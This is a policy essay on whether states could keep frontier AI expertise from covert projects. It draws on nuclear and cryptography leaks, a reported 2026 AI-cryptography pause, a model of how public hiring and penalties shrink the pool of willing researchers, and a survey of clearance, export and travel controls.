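The Soviet Union also sent home the German and Austrian scientists it had put to work after the war. One of them, Gernot Zippe, had helped develop a gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the kind of uranium used in bombs. He left in 1956 without his notes and rebuilt the machine largely from memory at the University of Virginia.

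The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme in ostensibly civilian institutes and kept it secret for about 15 years. In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected on a trip to France and told British intelligence about the programme.

A democratic government could copy the flats and pay that the Soviet Union gave its weapons scientists. The closed border and the fear of the secret police would be much harder to copy, and they probably did more than the shops to keep people from talking. The arrangement also could not survive the state's bankruptcy, which is why Western governments were paying those scientists a few years later.

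### A. Q. Khan's job in Amsterdam

Zippe's centrifuge reached Pakistan through an ordinary, lawful job. In the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were jointly developing centrifuges through a company called Urenco. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist with a Belgian doctorate, joined one of its Dutch subcontractors in 1972. He had only a limited security clearance, but because he read German, his employer sent him to the enrichment plant at Almelo for 16 days in late 1974 to help translate documents on an advanced German design.

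India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan had already offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister. A colleague, Frits Veerman, saw classified drawings at Khan's home and reported his suspicions. The firm took Khan off centrifuge work in October 1975. He went to Pakistan in December and did not come back.

Khan took designs with him and, just as usefully, the names of the firms that made the parts. Many of these firms sold to Pakistan legally, because export rules barely covered individual components. Pakistan still took until about the mid-1980s to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and it first tested one in 1998. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he had not properly received the summons.

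From 1987 Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings of a bomb. The business lasted until Western agencies intercepted a shipment to Libya in 2003. Covert programmes had by then drawn for almost three decades on what Khan acquired during three and a half years at a subcontractor.

Before he left, Khan would have looked like a success for containment because he worked full-time on a lawful project for governments that wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But that job gave him the knowledge he took. A state that contracts its AI research to private firms, as the Pentagon partly does, runs the same risk with every engineer and translator those firms employ. Khan took plans for machines that Pakistan still had to build, but these employees could take the weights of an AI model, which are close to a finished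 product for anyone with the chips to run them.

### How public-key cryptography arose outside the agencies

All the nuclear leaks needed someone who had been inside a secret programme. Cryptography, the study of codes and how to break them, was harder to contain because outsiders made some of the key discoveries independently.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), founded in 1952, intercepts and deciphers foreign communications. It became one of the country's largest employers of mathematicians, and from 1959 a contractor ran a research centre for it in Princeton. Very little serious work on codes took place in public before the 1970s.

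At that time, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key first, often by courier. Every pair needed its own key, so a network of 100 people needed 4,950 keys. Public-key cryptography lets two strangers agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they send each other.

James Ellis at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had the basic idea of public-key cryptography in 1970. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all this secret until 1997, but researchers outside it reached similar results. The timeline in BB Tech Tools' *What Am I?* (2026) records that Ralph Merkle sketched a related scheme for a class project at Berkeley in 1974. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the same method as Williamson's, which they had found independently.

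GCHQ's staff kept their invention of public-key cryptography secret for 27 years, but Diffie and Hellman independently published the idea after six. Better pay or stricter secrecy at GCHQ would not have prevented this. Recruiting known experts would also have missed two of the inventors, since Merkle was a student and Diffie had spent long stretches travelling around America asking people what they knew about codes.

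In 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to warn that publishing cryptography papers might break arms-export law. He worked for the National Security Agency (NSA) but gave only his home address. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the IEEE went ahead with its planned symposium, although faculty advisers presented some students' papers so that the presenters would have their universities' legal backing. The government took no action. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress scholarship and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

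The NSA sought more influence over what cryptographers published. In 1978, at its urging, the government put secrecy orders on two cryptographic inventions, but lifted them within months after protests. In 1981 a panel of academics and NSA representatives recommended that authors send their papers to the agency for review before publishing. The scheme was voluntary, so authors could ignore the agency's advice.

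The NSA had more success in keeping differential cryptanalysis secret. This is a way of attacking a cipher by comparing how small changes in a message alter the coded result. IBM researchers found it in 1974 while designing a cipher that became a federal standard. The NSA already knew about it and asked them to say nothing. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published their own version around 1990, so the secret had lasted at least 16 years. It may have lasted that long because few people outside intelligence agencies were trying to break ciphers for much of that time.

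### The request to pause in 2026

By 2026 commercial laboratories could make such discoveries with AI. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks found with its Mythos Preview model. One was on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The other greatly reduced the security of HAWK, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The HAWK attack took one researcher and the model 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Neither attack affected systems in use.

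The companies kept other results secret. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

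Accounts of what happened next conflict. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that all three had paused at the NSA's request, Google in November and, according to one of the two, Anthropic in October (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The agency disputed such reports on 8 December (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

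The same two sources said that the NSA was considering stricter rules, under which AI researchers might need government security clearances for sensitive work on codes and the agency might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the toughest American restrictions on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

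In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and they did not mention a pause.

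The companies seem to have kept the details of the attacks secret for some months so far, but on 2 December the government announced that such weaknesses exist. Flerov had to infer from missing articles that something important was going on, whereas a foreign laboratory can now learn from an official announcement that there are weaknesses to find. It also knows that two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third company with a similar model might find some too.

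The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within national borders or a handful of AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but what happened to GCHQ's secret supports her argument.

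The strongest argument for secrecy here is that it only has to last until people have replaced the weak codes. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will take longer, so even a six-month delay would help. A secret method for training more capable AI, however, would be just as useful to outsiders who learned it later, so delay would help only if governments used the time to prepare in some other way.

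The pause has also set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of the Reuters sources, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese laboratories are pursuing the same research, the pause has used up about two-thirds of that lead. A clearance rule would also shut out many of the companies' foreign staff. The other source said some cryptographers from outside the United States might lose access to their own work once the government classified it. They would still remember their findings and would have a new reason to work elsewhere.

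### Which case AI resembles

The programmes lost their secrets at very different speeds:

| Secret | Insiders had it by | Outsiders had it by | How outsiders got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| American plutonium bomb design | 1945 | 1945 | Spies at Los Alamos |
| Urenco centrifuge designs | early 1970s | 1975 | An employee took them |
| Public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | about 1990 | Independent discovery |

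Spies and disloyal employees got knowledge out sooner than outsiders discovered it independently, which took six to 16 years in these cases. The spies and employees were also more selective, since they took what a particular government wanted, while Diffie and Hellman published for everyone. However, the table lists famous failures and omits secrets that never got out.

AI today resembles cryptography after 1976 more than nuclear physics in 1942. Wartime nuclear physics was a small academic field whose members had few other employers and a common enemy. AI has thousands of technical staff at competing companies and a vast published literature, and newcomers can learn most of the basics without anyone's permission. A state programme that began now would, like the NSA by the 1990s, face a field that already had its own textbooks, companies and customers.

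The nuclear cases are a better guide to what happens after a leak. Soviet scientists had the American design in 1945 but no bomb until 1949, and Pakistan took about a decade after Khan's theft to produce enough enriched uranium. Obtaining materials and building factories delayed both countries. A covert AI project with leaked methods would still need chips, so a government could slow it down even after the secret got out. The delay would probably be much shorter than Pakistan's, because chips are sold around the world, whereas Pakistan had to build its own centrifuges.

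How long a new training method would stay secret depends on how many people are looking for it. Open developers are currently several months behind the frontier, which suggests that many company secrets don't last much longer than that. A public programme that employed most of the leading researchers could keep its secrets longer, because it would employ most of the people who might otherwise rediscover its methods. Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret while few outsiders were looking for it. But AI is making the search cheaper. HAWK had survived two years of expert review before one researcher using an AI model broke it in 60 hours. Even if a government hired every specialist in a narrow field, someone with a good model and $100,000 might still discover its secret.

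## How far would public jobs and criminal penalties shrink the pool open to a covert project?

If a state hired three in ten of the people able to build frontier AI, without knowing which of them might break the law, it would shrink the group willing to join a covert project by about a sixth. Even that figure relies on a generous assumption about how much a public job changes people's minds. Hiring would shrink the group much more if the state could identify those willing to join, but nobody knows how to do that reliably. Criminal penalties could shrink it further if people expect to get caught.

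### One researcher's choice

Suppose a researcher earns $2 million a year at a lawful company, and a covert project offers her $5 million for a year's work. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the authorities will find out. If they do, she faces prison, the loss of her shares and the end of her career, which she would pay $20 million to avoid. On money alone, the covert offer is worth

$5 million − (10% × $20 million) = $3 million

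The covert offer is worth $3 million to her, $1 million more than her present job, so a public post would keep her out of the project only if it were worth more than that. A post paying $500,000, which is far above the US federal pay ceiling, would make no difference because her present lawful job is better.

A researcher deciding whether to join a covert project would also care about the work. The project has to keep its data centre small, so someone at Google would probably lose compute by joining, while a university researcher might get more than she had ever used. Neither could publish her results or discuss them with anyone outside the team.

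A researcher's beliefs could outweigh both the appeal of a public job and the threat of criminal penalties. Someone who thinks a ban is foolish might break it for very little money, while someone who fears superintelligence might refuse any sum. According to the Wilson Center, the Russian scientists whom Ball and Gerber surveyed mostly felt a strong moral responsibility for how others used their research. They also tended to put Russia's interests above their own, and a majority approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad. Such patriotism would keep a researcher out of a foreign covert project but could draw her into one run by her own government.

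Now suppose our researcher is so reluctant to break the law that she would want an extra $2.6 million to do it. The covert offer is then worth only $400,000 to her, and she stays in her current job without any help from the state. But if an international halt closes her company and the best lawful job she can find is writing ordinary software for $200,000, she takes the covert offer. A public post at $500,000 would keep her out of the covert project.

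Public jobs work best on people who are reluctant to join a covert project but have just lost good work, as many Soviet weapons scientists had in 1992. A public job would also give them more to lose if they later took a covert offer, especially if the state held back part of their pay for several years.

### Adding up the choices

To see how state hiring affects a whole field, let *N* be the number of people with the right skills and *w* the share of them who would join a covert project if asked. Before the state hires anyone, the pool of willing recruits is *N·w*.

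The state then hires a share *h* of the field. Its recruits may have been more or less willing than average before being hired, so let *s* be the ratio of their willingness to the field's average (0.5 if they were half as willing). The state therefore hires *N·h·w·s* willing people.

Some of them will still be willing after they take the job. If *r* is the part of their willingness that remains, hiring removes *N·h·w·s·(1 − r)* people from the pool, and what is left is

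willing pool = N·w·(1 − h·s·(1 − r))

Take a field of 10,000 people, 5% of them willing. The state hires 30% of the field, and its recruits are as willing as anyone else. For *r*, the only available figure comes from Ball and Gerber's survey, in which 12% of scientists with Western grants would consider working in countries such as Iran, against 25% of the rest. That makes *r* 12/25, or 0.48, and the pool falls from 500 to 422:

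500 × (1 − 0.3 × 1 × 0.52) = 422

All of these values except *r* are guesses, and other choices give quite different answers:

| Whom the state hires | Number hired | Willing pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 500 |
| 30% of the field, as willing as average | 3,000 | 422 |
| 30% of the field, half as willing as average | 3,000 | 461 |
| Exactly the willing people | 500 | 240 |
| The whole field | 10,000 | 240 |

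The row with half-willing recruits is probably more realistic than the one above it, because public bodies tend to attract people who would have turned down a covert project anyway.

Every pool in the table is larger than the 199 people credited on DeepSeek-V3, even when the state hires everyone in the field. On these numbers, a covert project would have enough potential recruits, but its organisers would still have to find people willing to join, and some of those would lack the particular skills needed.

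The programme's spending could also attract newcomers to the field. If 1,000 people entered because of it, and 5% of them were willing to join a covert project, they would add 50 people to the pool. The pool would then total 472 if the state's recruits were as willing as average, or 511 if they were half as willing. The second total is higher than if the state had hired nobody, and in that case 780 newcomers would be enough to cancel the whole effect of the hiring.

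The share hired, *h*, should count only people with real jobs, because a researcher who attends two workshops a year at the government's expense is as free to join a covert project as she was before. The American schemes for Soviet weapons experts could report that they had "engaged" tens of thousands of people, according to the Arms Control Association, but they never created more than a few thousand jobs, if that.

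### Why it matters more whom the state hires

Hiring the 500 people who might join a covert project shrinks the pool as much as hiring all 10,000, because the other 9,500 would never have joined. Employing those 9,500 may benefit the country in other ways, but it doesn't help containment.

Public jobs would cost far less per person removed from the pool if they went only to researchers willing to join a covert project. Matching private employers' pay would cost about $3.7 million a year per researcher on average, so 3,000 recruits would cost about $11 billion a year. If those recruits were as willing as average, hiring them would remove 78 people from the pool, at about $143 million a year per person removed. Hiring exactly the 500 willing people would cost under $2 billion a year and remove 260 of them, at about $7 million each.

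Even a mediocre test of willingness would help a great deal. A test that flagged 80% of the willing and wrongly flagged 10% of everyone else would pick out 400 willing people and 950 others. If the state hired those 1,350 people, the pool would shrink to 292, far fewer than would remain if it hired 3,000 people at random.

American officials had few ways of telling whether their programmes were reaching the scientists most likely to sell weapons knowledge, according to The Diplomat's *Spotting Nuclear Weapons Scientists* (2011). Willingness to sell was even harder to establish than expertise. The article gives the example of Vyacheslav Danilenko, who spent much of his career at a Soviet weapons laboratory and later worked in Iran on making tiny diamonds with explosives. In 2011 newspapers named him as the foreign expert whom UN inspectors suspected of helping Iran with explosives tests relevant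 to a bomb. He denied working on weapons. An official reading his CV in the 1990s might have taken him for either a bomb expert or a manufacturer of industrial diamonds.

Researchers could also abuse a policy of hiring people who seem willing to do covert work. If they learned that the best public jobs went to such people, some would pretend to be willing.

Skill is much easier to observe than willingness to join a covert project, so a state could concentrate on the 150 or so people whom David Luan would trust with a huge computing budget. If 5% of them were willing to join, that would be seven or eight people, and hiring all 150 would reduce it to three or four. Averages are a poor guide with numbers this small, because one exceptional person who joined could matter more than the other 149.

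### Does a public job really halve willingness?

A value of 12/25 for *r* implies that public employment removes just over half of people's willingness. It is probably too favourable to hiring, because the grant holders may have been less willing to begin with. Suppose that 18% of the grant holders, rather than 25%, would have considered going to Iran if they had never had a grant. Then their original willingness was 18/25 of the others', and the grants left 12/18 of it. With 30% of the field hired, the pool falls only to 464:

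500 × (1 − 0.3 × 18/25 × 6/18) = 464

A state that hires its own citizens also looks more like a Russian funder than a Western one, and Russian grants made no difference to willingness. If public jobs had no effect either, *r* would be 1 and the pool would stay at 500, though a generous salary might reduce willingness where those small grants did not.

Some evidence favours the schemes. The Wilson Center reports that 61% of respondents in the same survey agreed that Western money had encouraged Russian scientists to do more work with non-military uses. But respondents were judging scientists in general, and doing more of this work does not show that anyone became less willing to go abroad.

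A full-time post could also have a stronger effect than a part-time grant, because it would fill most of a researcher's week and put her among colleagues who might notice if she began working for someone else. This is the best reason to think that *r* could be lower than 12/25 in an AI programme. I still don't expect it to be lower, because the survey's respondents were short of money and most AI researchers are not.

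### What public money does to the rest of the field

A large programme changes pay and careers for people it never hires. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the supply of trained scientists responds slowly to higher pay. When a government spends more on research, much of the money therefore raises the wages of existing scientists. Goolsbee (1998) found this effect in American wage data in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* and calculated that conventional estimates of what such spending achieves may be 30–50% too high.

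The data ran from 1968 to 1994, when much of the federal research money went to defence. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, whose skills the Pentagon wanted, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Companies without federal money had to match the higher salaries, so they could afford less research.

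A public programme that bids up AI salaries would also make a covert project more expensive to staff, since the project has no subsidy to cover the increase. This could be decisive for an organiser with little money but would matter little to a state. If pay rose by 20%, a team of 200 people earning $2 million a year each would cost $480 million a year instead of $400 million.

Public hiring would mostly draw people away from lawful companies. If the state hires 3,000 people and 5% of them are willing to work on an unauthorised project, the other 2,850 would only ever have worked for lawful employers. Containment depends on how many people the hiring takes from unauthorised projects. That is at most 150, and only 78 after excluding those who remain willing in their new jobs.

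More recently, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) found in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* that public research money increases private research. They compared industries across the rich countries of the OECD and firms within France. Governments may fund industries that are growing anyway, which would make the funding look more effective than it is. To reduce this bias, the researchers used predicted changes in defence research budgets, which depend less on how well a particular industry is doing. In the working-paper version, a 10% increase in government-funded research led, on average, to a 5–6% increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. Private research in the same industry abroad also rose.

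The two findings can both be true, because Moretti and colleagues measured company spending, and part of the extra spending may be the higher salaries that Goolsbee described. Goolsbee also accepted that higher pay eventually draws more people into science. The worst outcome for containment would be a programme that took few willing people out of the pool at first and then, over several years, paid for a larger field at home and abroad.

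A halt on AI research would change this, because companies could not lawfully expand that research. They could still expand closely related work, such as applying existing models, and people who did it would learn some of the same skills.

Companies would also replace the people they lost. Evidence on how a field adjusts comes from *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science* (Borjas and Doran, 2014), a study of the Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States after 1990. Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately and focused on different subjects. Almost 20% of Soviet papers were on differential equations, for example, compared with 5% of American ones. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans in subjects where the newcomers were strong with Americans in subjects where they were not.

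American mathematicians who faced the new competition published less, and many moved to lower-ranked institutions or stopped publishing early. The total output of American mathematics did not grow. University posts and journal space seem to have limited how many people could do mathematics, so each arrival displaced someone.

The same process should work in reverse when a state hires researchers away from companies. Hiring 3,000 of them would open 3,000 well-paid posts, and the companies would train others to fill them. The 1,000 newcomers in the example could easily arrive this way, since AI companies, unlike universities in the 1990s, are used to growing quickly.

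### Why so few people sold their expertise

Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005) argue in *Diversion of Nuclear, Biological, and Chemical Weapons Expertise*, a briefing from the research organisation RAND, that a simple model of supply and demand overlooks the barriers and disincentives that kept the number of actual cases of diversion in the former Soviet Union low. This section has so far relied on such a model, by assuming that people sell their expertise to the highest bidder after allowing for risk and conscience.

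Few Russian weapons experts had sold their secrets by 2000, according to *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000). A simple market model would have predicted many more cases, since tens of thousands of people had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen in Russian cities, and several governments wanted to buy. A bomb designer who sells shoes on a street corner has almost nothing to lose financially, so something other than money must have held most of these people back. Family ties, patriotism, fear of the security services and not knowing whom to approach are plausible reasons.

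I think the objection is right about the researcher's choice but does less damage to the formula, which takes the willing share *w* as given and does not assume that pay determines it. Still, if barriers are the main thing keeping researchers out of covert projects, a state may gain more from strengthening them than from raising salaries, and a small public programme with modest pay would lose less than a comparison of the competing offers suggests.

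Some of these barriers are weaker in AI, where engineers can work remotely and already know people in other countries who do the same work. National loyalty and fear of prosecution could still deter them from joining a covert project.

Parachini and colleagues also argue that the threat extended beyond scientists to skilled technicians, retirees, and administrative and support staff with access to sensitive information. The people useful to a covert AI project would similarly include those who can keep a large cluster of chips running and former employees who remember which training methods failed. A recruitment programme aimed at well-known researchers would miss most of them. Counting them increases *N*, so a state that hired the same 3,000 people would employ a smaller share of the field.

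### The chance of getting caught

The researcher at the beginning estimated that she had a 10% chance of getting caught and that it would cost her $20 million. If a state doubled either number, the covert offer would be worth another $2 million less to her, and she would refuse it. In practice, people seem to respond much more to a higher chance of getting caught than to a heavier punishment.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reached this conclusion in a 2013 review of research on crime, which the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016) summarised for policymakers. In a later version, Nagin, in *Deterrence*, is more specific. What deters is the certainty of apprehension, rather than the severity of what follows. He relies on five studies of imprisonment that he considers convincing:

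- In a randomised trial, the threat of an imminent spell in jail, even a short one, got many people to pay overdue court fines.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar people with one such conviction.
- Longer federal sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect.
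- Offending in Florida did not drop noticeably at 18, when young people start to face adult courts and much harsher sentences.
- In a national survey, young men who reached the age for adult courts thought they were more likely to go to jail for stealing a car, by 5.2 percentage points on average, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

Nagin infers that the first months of a possible sentence deter people far more than extra years added to an already long one. The California law deterred some crime, but its costs probably far exceeded its benefits. On this evidence, the 20-year maximum in the Sanders–Casar bill would deter only a few more people than a five-year maximum would, whereas doubling the number of investigators might deter many more.

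The effect of swift punishment on deterrence is less settled. A review published by the consultancy NSI (2024) ranks speed behind likelihood but ahead of severity. Nagin thinks there is too little research to say, and that speed could strengthen or weaken deterrence, because some offenders would rather get a prison term over with.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns street crime, much of it by young men with little money. AI researchers may well be easier to deter. Nagin suggests that the certainty of being caught matters so much partly because an arrest alone can cost people their reputation, their job and the respect of friends and family, whatever the sentence. A researcher with $20 million in shares and a reputation in the field has more to lose from an arrest than a car thief does. Exposure might end her career even without a conviction.

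Public jobs and criminal penalties do not help when a recruit's own government runs the covert project. She faces no risk of arrest at home, and the few people who know about her work may admire her for it. Foreign governments could threaten to arrest her when she travels or to freeze her assets abroad, but these threats would matter only if she wanted to travel or kept money outside her country.

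### How much effort a ban would remove

Scher is the only source that quantifies the effect of a ban. He expects effort on frontier AI research to fall to about 1–10% of its previous level if states make such research a crime. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible the enforcement is.

It measures total effort, including money and compute, so it does not translate directly into people. If it did, a field of 10,000 people would shrink to between 100 and 1,000. A pool of 100 would be too small for a covert project to assemble a team as large as DeepSeek's, while a pool of 1,000 would be enough for five such teams.

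The 5% willing share used above lies within Scher's range. At that share, law, stigma and conscience together keep 9,500 people out of the pool, and hiring 3,000 people keeps out another 78. The comparison is partly circular, because the 5% was a guess and many of the 9,500 would refuse even without a ban. But the arithmetic holds for any starting value. If a state halved the willing share to 2.5% by making detection more likely, the pool would fall to 250 without any hiring. Hiring the whole field instead would shrink it only slightly further.

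### He Jiankui

At least one gene-editing researcher has defied both the rules and the opinion of his field. In November 2018 He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited with CRISPR when they were embryos, to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines forbade the experiment, and scientists around the world condemned it.

A Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) and convicted two of his colleagues, according to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019). By then, three gene-edited children had been born. Chemistry World reported that the court found the men had knowingly broken China's regulations and ethical principles. Chinese authorities also found that He Jiankui's team had falsified regulatory paperwork, according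 to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientist Behind First CRISPR-Modified Babies Sentenced to Three Years in Prison*.

The rules and the stigma did not stop He Jiankui, and he had little reason to expect prison because China had no specific crime of implanting edited embryos. The court convicted him of practising medicine illegally. A journalist, not the authorities, discovered the project by finding its entry in a public register of clinical trials, and He, who wanted recognition, released videos about the twins. The organisers of a covert AI project would not register it, and they could benefit from a powerful model without telling anyone they had it.

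The punishment may have deterred others. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, had announced in 2019 that he also wanted to implant edited embryos, but he did not go ahead after Russia's health ministry called it premature. No similar birth seems to have occurred in the next several years. The rules, the stigma and He's prison sentence all discouraged such work, so it is impossible to say which mattered most. He left prison in 2022 and soon opened a new laboratory in Beijing.

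Lawful research has continued and is making the forbidden step easier. In June 2026 researchers reported editing single-cell human embryos with a newer technique that may make it possible to engineer embryos (The Irish Times, *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions*, 2026). Some scientists feared that this would encourage others to go further (Tangermann, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*, 2026). A halt on frontier AI that still allowed research on smaller models would face the same problem.

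Team size is probably the most important difference between He Jiankui's project and a covert AI project. The court convicted three people in He's case. If 5% of a field would join a forbidden project, an organiser with 60 trusted colleagues can expect to recruit three. Recruiting 42, roughly the number needed to do the work of the team that built Kimi K2 if AI tools quadrupled everyone's output, would mean approaching 840 people, and the 798 who refused could report the organiser. A stigma that failed to stop He could therefore still stop a covert AI project, as long as it needs dozens of people.

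## How do states monitor and restrict people with the expertise?

States have strong powers over people who have agreed to keep government secrets and much weaker powers over everyone else, including most AI researchers, who work for companies or universities and have never seen a classified document. China has gone furthest in closing this gap, reportedly by requiring leading AI staff at private companies to ask permission before they travel abroad, though nobody has yet measured the effect. Proposals for policing an international halt to AI development would extend monitoring to tens of thousands of people. Almost all of them would be innocent, and so would most of the people flagged by a screening test.

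### Powers already in use

| Control | Who it covers | What officials check | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security clearance (US) | Staff and contractors who need classified information, normally citizens | Finances, foreign ties, criminal record, drug use, honesty | Loss of the clearance and often the job; up to ten years in prison for leaking defence secrets |
| Secrecy order on a patent (US) | Anyone who applies for a US patent | Whether publishing the invention would harm national security | Loss of the patent; up to two years in prison |
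| Review before publication (US) | Present and former officials who signed an agreement | Whether a manuscript contains secrets | Loss of the author's earnings; prosecution for disclosing secrets |
| "Deemed export" rule (US) | Anyone who shares controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the country | The technology and the recipient's nationality | Fines; up to 20 years in prison |
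| Student vetting (UK) | Most foreign postgraduates and researchers in sensitive subjects | Research topic, earlier studies, funding | Refusal of a visa |
| Exit ban (China) | Citizens who have broken technology-export rules, among others | The reason for a trip, with documents and data | For leaving illegally, detention and a further ban of up to three years |

Roughly four million Americans hold a security clearance. Investigators go through up to ten years of an applicant's homes, jobs and foreign contacts. Large debts count against applicants because a foreign intelligence service could offer to pay them off. Once cleared, holders must report foreign travel, and automated searches look for new arrests or debts. These checks can show only that investigators found no serious reason for distrust. British security reached the same conclusion about Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets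 to the Soviet Union. Few people at AI companies need a clearance for their ordinary work, although the rules the NSA was reportedly considering for cryptography would change that for some of them.

Secrecy orders apply to private inventors as well. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies, which can ask it to forbid disclosure for a year at a time. About 6,000 such orders were in force in the early 2020s. But the orders cover only inventions submitted for a patent, and a company can keep a training method as a trade secret instead.

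American intelligence officers must sign a lifelong agreement to submit their manuscripts to their agencies for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court made Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, hand over his earnings from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim that it contained secrets. People who never signed such an agreement are much freer to publish. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which American law treats as classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. Scher cites this rule as a precedent for keeping AI algorithms from spreading. Courts have hardly tested the rule. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after others published similar material.

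Under the deemed-export rule, explaining a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese colleague in California counts as exporting it to China and requires a licence. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a permanent resident of the United States. Published work, ordinary university teaching and basic research intended for publication are also exempt, so the rule affects chip companies far more than AI researchers. Under the related rules on arms exports, John Reece Roth, a retired engineering professor in Tennessee, was sentenced to four years in prison in 2009, partly because he had let a Chinese and an Iranian student work on an Air Force drone project.

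Britain vets foreign students and researchers in some subjects, including AI, before they arrive. Its officials turned down 1,104 applicants in 2022, up from 128 in 2020, according to the *Guardian*. Part of the rise came from a decision in 2021 to vet researchers as well as students. Since 2020 the United States has barred graduate students with links to China's military research. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk estimated in 2021 that this could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who started American graduate courses in science and technology each year. This kind of vetting happens once, before most applicants have the expertise that would cause concern. It can reveal a past link to a weapons institute, but it is a very poor guide to what applicants will be willing to do a decade later.

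Companies protect their secrets mostly through employment contracts and trade-secret law. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was setting up a business in China. He had begun copying them in 2022, and Google found out in late 2023.

Some democracies restrict travel too. Since 2022, Taiwan has required people who work on key technologies with government funding to get approval before visiting mainland China, and those who don't can be fined up to NT$10 million (about $300,000). The United States can revoke a passport on national-security grounds, as it did with that of former CIA officer Philip Agee, but it does not generally require scientists to get approval to travel.

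### What China has published

China's state secrets law already requires people with access to such secrets to get approval before going abroad, including for some time after they leave the job. The law did not cover most of the country's best AI engineers because they made their careers at private companies.

The new regulation is State Council Order No. 841, which the government published on 31 July 2026 and brought into force on 15 September. It has 19 articles, many of them about such things as overseas scams and visa agents. Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) gives the Chinese text of the opening articles with a translation. Article 4 lets officials stop a Chinese citizen from leaving on three grounds:

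- The police have detained the person for crossing the border illegally or obtaining travel documents by fraud. The ban lasts from six months to three years.
- The person has broken the law abroad in a way that endangers national security and interests. The ban again lasts from six months to three years, counted from their return.
- The person has broken rules on export control or the import and export of technology, in a way that *may* endanger China's industrial or technological security. The article sets no limit on how long this ban lasts.

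The third ground, the one that matters for AI, requires a breach of the rules and a possible danger, but officials do not have to show that any harm occurred. Song and Guan (2026), two lawyers who advise companies in China, conclude that officials cannot ban anyone solely because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese trade-control body, reads the article more broadly. Its *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) describes the article as a clear basis for bans whenever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of export rules or similar laws. The wording fits the lawyers' reading better, since each ground starts with something the person did wrong.

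The protection that gives an AI researcher depends on what counts as exporting technology. Song and Guan tell companies to ask whether remote access, cloud storage or a conversation might qualify. They recommend a legal review before an employee joins a foreign competitor, and name AI among the fields that need particular care. This is cautious advice to clients, and no court has endorsed it. But if officials treated conversations as exports, an engineer could break the rules by explaining her old work to new colleagues in London.

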